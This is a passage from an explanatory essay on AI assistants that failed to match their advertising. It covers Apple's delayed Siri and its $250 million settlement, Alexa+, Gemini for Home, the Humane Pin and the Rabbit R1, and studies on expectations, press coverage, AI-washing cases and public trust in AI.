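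The two accounts may both be right. In March 2025 Bloomberg reported on an internal meeting where Robby Walker, a senior Siri manager, told staff that the features worked properly only between two-thirds and 80% of the time. Software that unreliable can still be filmed working, since a request that succeeds two times in three has a 96% chance of producing at least one good take in three attempts. A prototype could also have existed in one group while most of the Siri team had not seen it. Apple had evidence that could settle this, such as dated test builds, but did not publish it.

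Even an honest film of a prototype that failed every third time would have misled someone deciding whether to buy a phone in September, so whether the footage was faked also matters less than it seems. By then Apple had replaced live Siri demonstrations on stage with edited video, so viewers had no chance of seeing a failure.

### The watchdog and "Available Now"

The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, published its findings on Apple Intelligence in April 2025. It objected mainly to the words "Available Now" above a list of features on Apple's website. Some of those features had arrived in stages after the iPhone 16 launch, and the new Siri had not arrived at all. Apple disclosed this in small print, which the division found neither clear nor prominent enough.

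The division recommended that Apple change or drop the claim. Apple disagreed with part of the finding but agreed to follow the recommendations, and it had already withdrawn the "More Personal Siri" video. The division cannot fine anyone, so the practical effect was modest. The finding is useful mainly because it concerned a simple question, whether a feature was available yet.

### The $250 million settlement

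The same simplicity probably helped the customers who sued Apple in 2025. Buyers who sued over the first Siri lost in 2014, partly because they could not say how often it had to work. Peter Landsheft's complaint, filed in March 2025, alleged that Apple had advertised features that were not available on any phone, and that buyers had overpaid as a result.

Apple agreed to pay $250 million, and the settlement became public in May 2026. It admitted no wrongdoing and said it was settling claims about "the availability of two additional features". No court decided whether the advertisements were false. Lake (2026) sets out the terms in *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*:

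- It covers US residents who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 model in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, and did not resell it.
- The basic payment is $25 per phone, which can rise to $95 or fall, depending on how many people claim.
- Claims close on 21 December 2026, which is also the last day to opt out or object.
- The judge gave preliminary approval in July, and the final hearing is on 24 February 2027. Nobody gets paid before then.

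The newsletter TidBITS calculated how the payment varies with the number of claims, assuming roughly 37 million eligible phones. Its figures imply that about $175 million will be left for customers after legal fees and other costs, and the other rows can be calculated from that amount.

| Claims filed | Share of eligible phones | Payment per phone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 million or fewer | 5% | $95 |
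| 2.9 million | 8% | $61 |
| 7 million | 19% | $25 |
| 37 million | 100% | less than $5 |

Experts hired by the buyers' lawyers estimated that customers had overpaid by $61.06 per phone. In November the lawyers told the court that claimants would probably get at least that much. On the TidBITS figures, this means they expected claims for no more than about 8% of eligible phones. Those who file may well get back the full estimated overpayment, but the overpayment across all 37 million phones would total about $2.3 billion, nine times what Apple is paying.

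Tsai thought $25 was poor consolation for someone who had bought an $800 phone for features that never came, but could not think of a better remedy. Extending the return period would not have helped much, because most people no longer had their old phone to go back to.

### What Siri does now

Apple had postponed the new Siri until 2026. In February of that year, reports described a further delay to a version that used Google's Gemini models. Tsai records that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said in April that it would still come out that year. In June, Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, which it said it had rebuilt "from the ground up". According to Engadget, Apple used Gemini to train the models behind it.

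Apple promised the same kinds of abilities it had promised in 2024. Siri AI would find a restaurant that a friend had recommended in a message, or a hotel confirmation number in an old email. It would answer questions about what was on the screen and carry out tasks in apps, such as drafting an email or editing and sharing photos. It would also use the web to answer general questions and follow-up questions.

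Apple released Siri AI on 14 September 2026, 27 months after the first demonstration. Gizmodo's *Here's when you can finally download iOS 27 and Siri AI* notes that it launched only in English and as a "beta", the label Apple gave the first Siri in 2011. More languages followed on 26 October. It runs on the iPhone 15 Pro and every iPhone 16, so buyers covered by the settlement who kept their phones eventually got the new Siri, except for the more expressive voices and improved dictation, which need a newer model.

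Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that iPhones and iPads in the European Union would not have Siri AI at launch. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and said regulators had rejected all its proposals for supporting rival assistants safely. This is Apple's account, and the company has a commercial interest in the dispute. Apple also held Siri AI back in China while it dealt with regulators there.

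Reviewers mostly liked the new Siri. *The New Siri AI*, a blogger's summer review, called it "reliably intelligent. Finally", though it found the dictation a bit behind. Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*, called it "a much better Siri" after using it for a month.

Christoffel (2026) reports in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* that the technology writer David Pogue tried 125 requests after the release and was impressed. Christoffel found the list useful because years of disappointment had taught him to ask Siri only for reminders, timers, music and messages. He expected to need time to get used to asking for more.

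These verdicts come from professional Apple writers who chose their own requests, and several of them used test versions. They cannot be compared with the 83% that Siri scored in 2019 on Loup Ventures' 800 fixed questions. But reviewers with the same interests had complained about Siri for a decade, so their change of mind is some evidence that it improved.

Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* (2026) evaluated the first test version of the new Siri with requests that Apple had not chosen, taken from the original 2010 Siri demonstration.

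| Request from 2010 | Siri AI, June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| A romantic Italian restaurant near my office | Got it right, which earlier Apple versions had not |
| A table for two tomorrow at 7:30 | Could not book; offered to add it to the calendar or phone the restaurant |
| Where a film is showing in 3D IMAX | Found one 3D showing and one IMAX showing; could not sell tickets |
| What's happening here this weekend | Read out the user's own calendar, plus an event from a marketing email |
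| "Take me drunk I'm home" | Gave driving directions home |

Pixel Envy judged Siri AI better than any version of Siri that Apple had released and almost as good as the 2010 demonstration. The comparison slightly favors the 2010 app, because its makers chose the requests. Still, that free app could book a table in 2010, and Siri AI could not in June 2026. Siri AI had a far better grasp of English and understood the request, but it had no connection to a booking service.

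### Alexa+

Amazon also took a long time to turn a demonstration into a product. In September 2023 it showed a more conversational Alexa built on a language model and said customers would soon be able to try it. It presented Alexa+, the version it eventually sold, in February 2025. In March, CNBC, quoted in Wisconsin School of Business' *Siri's Growing Pains*, reported that Amazon had announced Alexa+ but still not released it. Early access began that spring and expanded slowly.

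Amazon promised that Alexa+ would hold a natural conversation, remember preferences such as a family member's diet, control the home, and run errands. It could book a table through OpenTable or a ride through Uber, and find someone to repair an oven. Alexa+ cost $19.99 a month but was free with Prime, which cost $14.99 a month, so few people had a reason to pay for Alexa+ alone.

Alexa+ opened to everyone in the United States in February 2026, almost a year after Amazon presented it. Amazon also put it on a website and in an app, and said that 97% of the devices it had sold could run it.

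Amazon said in January 2026 that people were having two to three times as many conversations with Alexa+ as with the old Alexa, and shopping with it three times as much. More conversation is expected from an assistant that talks better, and it is a real improvement on one that people used mainly for music and timers. The increase in shopping is less impressive than it sounds, because few Alexa owners seem to have bought anything by voice before. Most of the first users had also signed up for early access, so they were keener than the average owner.

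Tuohy also liked talking with the new assistants, but she complained about commands that no longer worked reliably. Amazon had replaced a dependable product with a more capable one, which was briefly a downgrade for people who mostly wanted to make coffee and turn on lights.

### Gemini for Home

In August 2025 Google announced that Gemini for Home would replace Google Assistant on its existing speakers and displays. Early access opened in the United States that October. Google promised that people could speak naturally and combine requests, for instance by asking it to turn off every light except the one in the bedroom. Free-flowing conversation and some home camera features required a subscription starting at $10 a month.

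A request to turn off every light but one is a fair example of what a language model adds. With a fixed intent for "turn off the lights", someone at Google would have had to anticipate exceptions and add a slot for them.

Google also used Gemini to summarize home camera footage. Ryan Whitwam of Ars Technica tried this at home and received a summary describing a deer briefly entering the family room, although there was no deer. The mistake was harmless, but a homeowner who gets a few of these will stop believing the summaries, including any that mention a burglar.

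Google had less to be embarrassed about than Apple, because it called the release early access and let customers opt in. However, it had planned to finish replacing Google Assistant with Gemini on phones by the end of 2025, and it postponed that date into 2026.

### The Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit R1

Two start-ups built new devices around the same promise. Humane, founded by two former Apple employees, released the AI Pin in April 2024 for $699 plus $24 a month. The wearer clipped it to a jacket, spoke to it, and read replies that a laser projected onto the palm. Humane presented it as a way to leave the phone behind. Reviewers found it slow, hot and often wrong, and The Verge reported that summer that returns had been outpacing sales. In February 2025 Humane sold most of its assets to HP for $116 million, and ten days later it switched off the online services the pins needed to answer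 questions.

The Rabbit R1, a $199 orange box with a small screen, was cheaper and was marketed with a bolder claim. Its maker said that a "large action model" had learned to operate apps as a person does, so the owner could just ask for a result. When the R1 shipped in spring 2024, it worked with four services (Spotify, Uber, DoorDash and the image generator Midjourney), fewer than Alexa's skills had offered eight years earlier. Rabbit kept releasing updates and later added an experimental agent that could use websites.

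Rabbit's idea was early, since AI agents now operate unfamiliar websites and software quite well. But customers in 2024 were paying for the device as it worked then. They already owned phones with better screens, and an app on those phones could call the same models.

### Which promises the makers have kept

Language models have improved so quickly that an assessment of an assistant can go out of date in months. The evidence on Siri is from summer and autumn 2026. The evidence on Alexa+ and Gemini for Home is mostly from late 2025 and early 2026, so the assessments of those two are the most likely to have changed.

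| Product | Promise | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Siri | Find things in the user's messages and email, and act on what is on the screen | Met in September 2026, two years after the phones went on sale; not on EU iPhones or in China at launch |
| Siri | Do errands with outside companies, as its founders planned | Could not book a table in a June 2026 test |
| Alexa+ | Hold a natural conversation | Met |
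| Alexa+ | Make the home easier to control | Mixed: easier to phrase a request, less certain that it would work |
| Alexa+ | Book and buy for the user | Partly met, through companies that have agreed to work with Amazon |
| Gemini for Home | Understand combined and loosely worded requests | Largely met in early access, with errors in camera summaries |
| Humane AI Pin | Take over much of what a phone does | Not met; the service has closed |
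| Rabbit R1 | Operate apps for the user | Not met when customers bought it |

The makers have mostly kept their promises about understanding people, which the old assistants most often failed to meet. Errands also require access to services such as a restaurant's booking system, which a better model does not provide. The companies that own these services have their own reasons for granting or refusing access. The Siri founders' commission plan of 2010 was meant to solve this problem. Amazon has signed up partners one at a time, much as it once collected skills, and Siri AI, at least in its first test version, offered to phone the restaurant.

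## What studies show about advertising, press coverage and trust

Apple disappointed iPhone 16 buyers partly by advertising a version of Siri they could not use. It is harder to say how much of people's disappointment with AI products in general comes from such advertising. Consumer researchers have studied this question for other products since the 1960s, and in recent years other researchers have tested it with AI.

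### Satisfaction and expectations

Expectation-disconfirmation is the finding that customers' satisfaction depends on how a product performs compared with what they expected. Its simplest form is:

satisfaction = *a* + *b* × (performance − expectation)

Here *a* is the rating customers give a product that does exactly what they expected, and *b* is how much the rating changes for each percentage point above or below their expectations. Suppose a voice assistant gets 70% of requests right, *a* is 5 out of 10, and *b* is 0.1. A customer who expected 90% rates it 5 + 0.1 × (70 − 90) = 3, while one who expected 60% rates it 6. Raising its accuracy to 80% or lowering both customers' expectations by ten percentage points would add a point to both ratings.

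Taken literally, the formula implies that a company could please everyone by promising nothing, so researchers usually also count performance on its own. *From Rights to Rites* (2026), a study of smart-home AI, adds that the theory treats expectations as fairly fixed before use. Smart speaker owners, however, revise theirs every time the device misunderstands them.

A rival theory, called assimilation, predicts the opposite because it holds that people see roughly what they expect to see. Suppose the real figure is 70% and customers' perceptions shift a quarter of the way towards the figure they expected. A customer who expected 90% then perceives 75%, and one who expected 60% perceives 67.5%, so the customer with higher hopes is happier. Overselling therefore hurts the seller under the first theory but helps under assimilation. Researchers can test which is right by varying the description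 while keeping the product the same.

### One product, several descriptions

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested a program that highlighted meeting requests in emails. People in a pilot test expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% to make sure it would disappoint. They recruited 400 online workers and excluded those who failed an attention check, leaving 325 who each handled 20 emails. One version of the program missed eight requests and raised two false alarms, while the other missed two and raised eight.

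Some participants first saw a gauge showing the program's 50% accuracy, some examples of how it decided, or a slider for choosing between more missed requests and more false alarms. Among people whose program mostly missed requests, those who had seen one of these introductions rated their acceptance of the program at 5.23 out of 7, against 4.56 for those who had seen none. The introductions made no difference to people whose program mostly raised false alarms. This group thought the program was about 71% accurate, probably because a wrong highlight is easy to ignore, whereas a missed request means scheduling the meeting by hand.

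This modestly supports expectation-disconfirmation theory. The introductions had no reliable effect when both versions were combined, and the comparison that did show an effect involved only 81 people. The slider also seemed to help most, but it was meant to give people control rather than lower their expectations. Expectations are also hard to lower. In a separate test, people who had just read that the program was right half the time still expected it to be right about 68% of the time.

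Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, found a larger effect. Participants planned a trip by chatting with what they thought was a bot, but a trained person was typing the replies. Beforehand, the researchers described the bot as a "trained professional travel assistant", a "shrewd travel executive", an "inexperienced teenager" or a "toddler", or gave no description. The people typing did not know which description, if any, each participant had read. The main experiment had 140 participants, and another 80 people only said whether they would try such a bot.

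| Average rating out of 5 | Described as competent | Described as not competent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would try it (people who never used it) | 2.95 | 1.50 |
| Expected it to be easy and useful | 3.10 | 2.41 |
| Found it easy and useful | 3.58 | 4.02 |
| Would go on using it | 3.42 | 4.25 |

People were more willing to keep using the bot if they had expected little from it, but far fewer wanted to try a bot whose description set low expectations. In a follow-up experiment with intermediate descriptions, such as "young student" and "recent graduate", only the bot described as a "toddler" gained much from low expectations.

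These results help to explain why companies oversell. Suppose, with invented figures, that a modest advert persuades 150 of every 1,000 people to try a product and 80% of them keep it, while a boastful advert persuades 300 and 60% keep it. The boastful advert gains 180 lasting customers instead of 120. It also disappoints 120 people instead of 30, but if they come to distrust AI in general, much of the harm falls on other companies.

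A newer study, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), complicates this. In it, 162 American online workers each used one of six language models for three tasks, including writing a message to an employer and inventing funny phrases from sets of letters. Each participant first saw a page giving a model's name and scores. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a stronger model for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest.

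Before starting, the oversold group rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and the undersold group at 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The study gave the oversold group weaker models on average, so model quality cannot explain why that group stayed more impressed. The description did not affect the quality of people's work, which depended on the model they actually used.

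Changes in people's opinions of the model correlated with whether it had met their expectations (0.47 and 0.50 on two scales) but hardly at all with the quality of their work (−0.01 and 0.11). This contrast is probably exaggerated, partly because another language model graded the work and its grades agreed only weakly with those of human judges, which would hide part of any real connection. Asking whether a model met your expectations is also close to asking whether your opinion of it fell.

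In Khadpe and colleagues' experiment the undersold users were keener, whereas in this one the oversold users were. The results may differ because the gap between the description and the system was larger in Khadpe's experiment. People told to expect a toddler would be very surprised by competent flight booking, but they can mistake one generation of language model for the next. If so, a company might be harmed by a large exaggeration, such as IBM's advertising for Watson, but not by a small one. This is a guess, since the two experiments also differed in their tasks, questions and systems.

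A false claim that a product uses AI can also raise expectations while having almost no effect once people start work. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) asked 28 students to click on targets with an office mouse. For some rounds, the researchers falsely told them that AI was steadying the cursor or adjusting it to their heart rate, and staged a small set-up error to make this believable. The students expected to do much better with the "AI" versions, at about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, against 3.6 for the plain mouse. Their speed, accuracy and ratings of the effort involved hardly changed. Some said the cursor felt "smoother", and none suspected a trick.

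The mouse worked whatever its label claimed, so the students had nothing to be disappointed about. These experiments lasted minutes, or one session at most, and the participants paid nothing. They show that descriptions change opinions, but cannot show how hospital staff feel about Watson after two years of typing patients' details into it.

### What newspapers printed

Most people first hear about AI products from the press or from advertising, and companies supply much of the material for both. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of Oxford's Reuters Institute analysed 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets over eight months. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

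For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who had been a researcher on Microsoft's Lumière project, paid readers to classify passages about AI from 30 years of The New York Times, starting in 1986. Optimistic passages outnumbered pessimistic ones throughout, including when the expert-system companies collapsed, so hostile coverage in that newspaper probably didn't cause the collapse.

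*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers almost 25,000 articles from 2018 to late 2023. Articles on business and on companies' technology tended to be positive, while those on regulation and security were neutral or negative.

Studies like these measure what newspapers printed, not whether it was accurate, who read it or what readers believed. An article about a product launch counts as industry-led even if it is scathing. Khadpe and colleagues quote an Ars Technica article that said Siri showed real potential but that such high expectations were "bound to be disappointed". Counting positive and negative words would not easily capture that mixed judgement, which would have been useful to buyers.

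Fast and Horvitz's paper refers to public perception in its title, but it measures the tone of newspaper coverage, which is a poor substitute for asking the public. To show that coverage raised expectations, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and record what they read. In the 1980s, investors' moods could just as easily have caused the swings in reporting on expert systems as resulted from them.

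Wilson suggests that researchers talking to journalists should mention older successes, such as spam filters and search engines, which show how long products take to mature. Wilson concedes that one careful researcher is unlikely to change public opinion. Companies issue far more announcements than any one researcher gives interviews.

### Does the hype cycle explain it?

The best-known account of disappointment with new technology is the "hype cycle", which the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995. In this model, a new technology triggers excitement, which rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climbs to a "plateau of productivity" as people learn what the technology is good for.

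Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) explain in *Semantic Web And Software Agents* that the model adds a bell-shaped curve for excitement to an S-shaped curve for technical maturity. If the bell comes early and the S later, the total will have a peak, a dip and a plateau whatever the technology. The shape therefore comes from the model's assumptions, so researchers have to check how many real technologies follow it.

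Few technologies seem to follow Gartner's hype cycle, which predicts early excitement, then disappointment, then wide use. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's annual charts of emerging technologies since 2000, which had covered more than 200 technologies. Only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, had moved through the stages even roughly as predicted, and more than 50 had appeared for a single year. In August 2024 The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through all three stages, and that six in ten of those that reach the disappointment stage never recover.

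Expert systems fit the cycle fairly well if business-rules software counts as their plateau. Watson for Oncology had the peak and the trough but no recovery. The cycle gives no way to tell in advance whether a technology will recover, so an investor who held on in 2018, believing that a plateau always follows, would have lost money.

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen defend a looser version, in which AI is a collection of techniques that each go through their own cycle, sometimes more than once. Their example is software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A 1996 review warned that organisations that did not invest in agents might be "committing commercial hara-kiri". Three years later its lead author co-wrote an article conceding that the expectations had been too high. Agents are now at the centre of the industry again. This version describes AI's history better, but with enough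 overlapping cycles the model can fit any history.

They also combined 16 published drawings of AI's "summers" and "winters" into one chart, after stretching each drawing so that its highest point was +10 and its lowest −10. This makes a mild dip in one drawing look as deep as a collapse in another. The chart shows when authors think the winters happened, but not how much funding or trust fell.

The fall can also have causes other than excitement. According to Wilson, James Hendler blamed the 1980s AI winter partly on computers becoming much cheaper, which would have hurt the makers of Lisp machines even if nobody had exaggerated. Hendler also blamed funding cuts, which fit the hype cycle better. To explain them, he quoted a 1973 British report that found AI had nowhere "produced the major impact that was then promised". Researchers had made most of those promises, before there was much of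 an AI industry to do any advertising.

### Cases against AI washing

Von Felten and colleagues' mouse is an example of AI washing, which is advertising a product as using AI when it doesn't, or overstating what its AI can do. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, have brought cases against AI washing under ordinary laws on deception.

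| Company | Regulator and date | The claim | What the regulator said | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphia, an investment adviser | SEC, March 2024 | AI used clients' own data to choose investments | It had no such ability | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | SEC, March 2024 | The "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 |
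| DoNotPay, a legal service | FTC, September 2024 | "The world's first robot lawyer" | It never tested whether its work matched a lawyer's | $193,000 |
| Presto, a restaurant supplier | SEC, January 2025 | Its software removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | None |
| Workado, a software firm | FTC, April 2025 | 98% accurate at detecting AI-written text | 53% accurate on general text | None |

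The companies settled these cases, so no court tested the regulators' findings. Presto and DoNotPay both claimed their products could do a whole job, as IBM and the makers of voice assistants often did. Workado's case is the clearest, because a coin toss would have been right about half the time.

In the largest case, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, in April 2025. Saniger had raised more than $42 million from investors and had told them that AI completed customers' purchases. The prosecutors alleged that contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand and that the true automation rate was effectively zero.

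The FTC has since narrowed its approach. In 2024 it had also acted against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce detailed fake customer reviews, because of what users might do with it. In December 2025 the commission, under new leadership, set the Rytr order aside as an unjustified burden on AI development, but it left the DoNotPay and Workado orders in place. Going into 2026, companies still risked FTC action for making false, checkable claims about their own AI, but less so for selling tools that others might misuse.

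These penalties are far smaller than the $250 million Apple agreed to pay customers in a private lawsuit. The companies were mostly small, and they had made claims that an investigator could check. Ginni Rometty's prediction that systems like Watson would one day inform every human decision would have been much harder to prosecute. Larger companies may have learned from these cases to be vague more than to be accurate, though there is no good measure of either.

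### From one bad product to distrust of AI

There is much stronger evidence that a bad product lowers people's trust in that product than that the distrust spreads to AI in general. Both must happen for expert systems, Watson and Siri to have made the public distrust AI, as people often say they did.

People lose trust in a product that fails if they can see that it has failed. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with a language model before choosing an answer. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-wrong model 21% of the time and the always-right model 67%. Without that feedback, they followed the always-wrong model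 48% of the time and the always-right model 38%.

Trust in the models started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Siri's users saw its mistakes within seconds, which fits how quickly the people Luger and Sellen interviewed gave up on harder requests. A general doctor in Mongolia who followed Watson's advice might not have learned for years, if ever, whether it was right.

*Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023), a review of earlier research, reports that unmet expectations easily led to distrust and disuse, especially among people who already thought badly of AI. People who dislike AI and report a bad experience with it may therefore have disliked it beforehand.

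Distrust might spread because customers cannot tell good products from bad ones, as in a used-car market full of "lemons". Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small market of this kind in *When Life Gives You AI*, where participants could delegate decisions to AI systems chosen from a pool of ten. People used AI too little when few of the systems were bad and too much when many were, and they learned only slightly from experience. Even people who could see each system's full quality scores delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Some of the reluctance to use AI therefore does not come from experience with bad products.

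Microsoft's paperclip seems to have put the students in Xiao and colleagues' experiment off a very similar product, a rare measured case of a bad reputation carrying over. In the student thesis *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, Work (2016) writes that companies in the 1990s associated AI with "overhype and underachievement" and would accept its techniques only if they were no longer called AI. Work interviewed 12 researchers for the thesis but bases this claim on a single article from 1997. Work also cites a 2008 editorial by Hendler noting that companies had warmed to the term again. If both are right, the damage to AI's name lasted less than two decades.

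Surveys show public worry about AI growing, but the timing doesn't fit the explanation that disappointing products caused it. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021, and 38% in 2022. The share rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed near that level in later surveys. By 2021, Siri was ten years old and Watson for Oncology's problems had been public for four years. The sharp rise came in the months after ChatGPT's release, when AI products had suddenly become much better.

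*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed before ChatGPT's release, people were using AI more but trusting it less and worrying about it more. Concern does not always imply distrust, since a person can worry about AI because they think it works.

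Disappointment with these products may have contributed to the public's distrust of AI today, but no experiment or survey described here has shown that it did. Testing this would require asking the same people over several years which AI products they had used, what they had expected, how each had turned out, and whether they then trusted the next one less.
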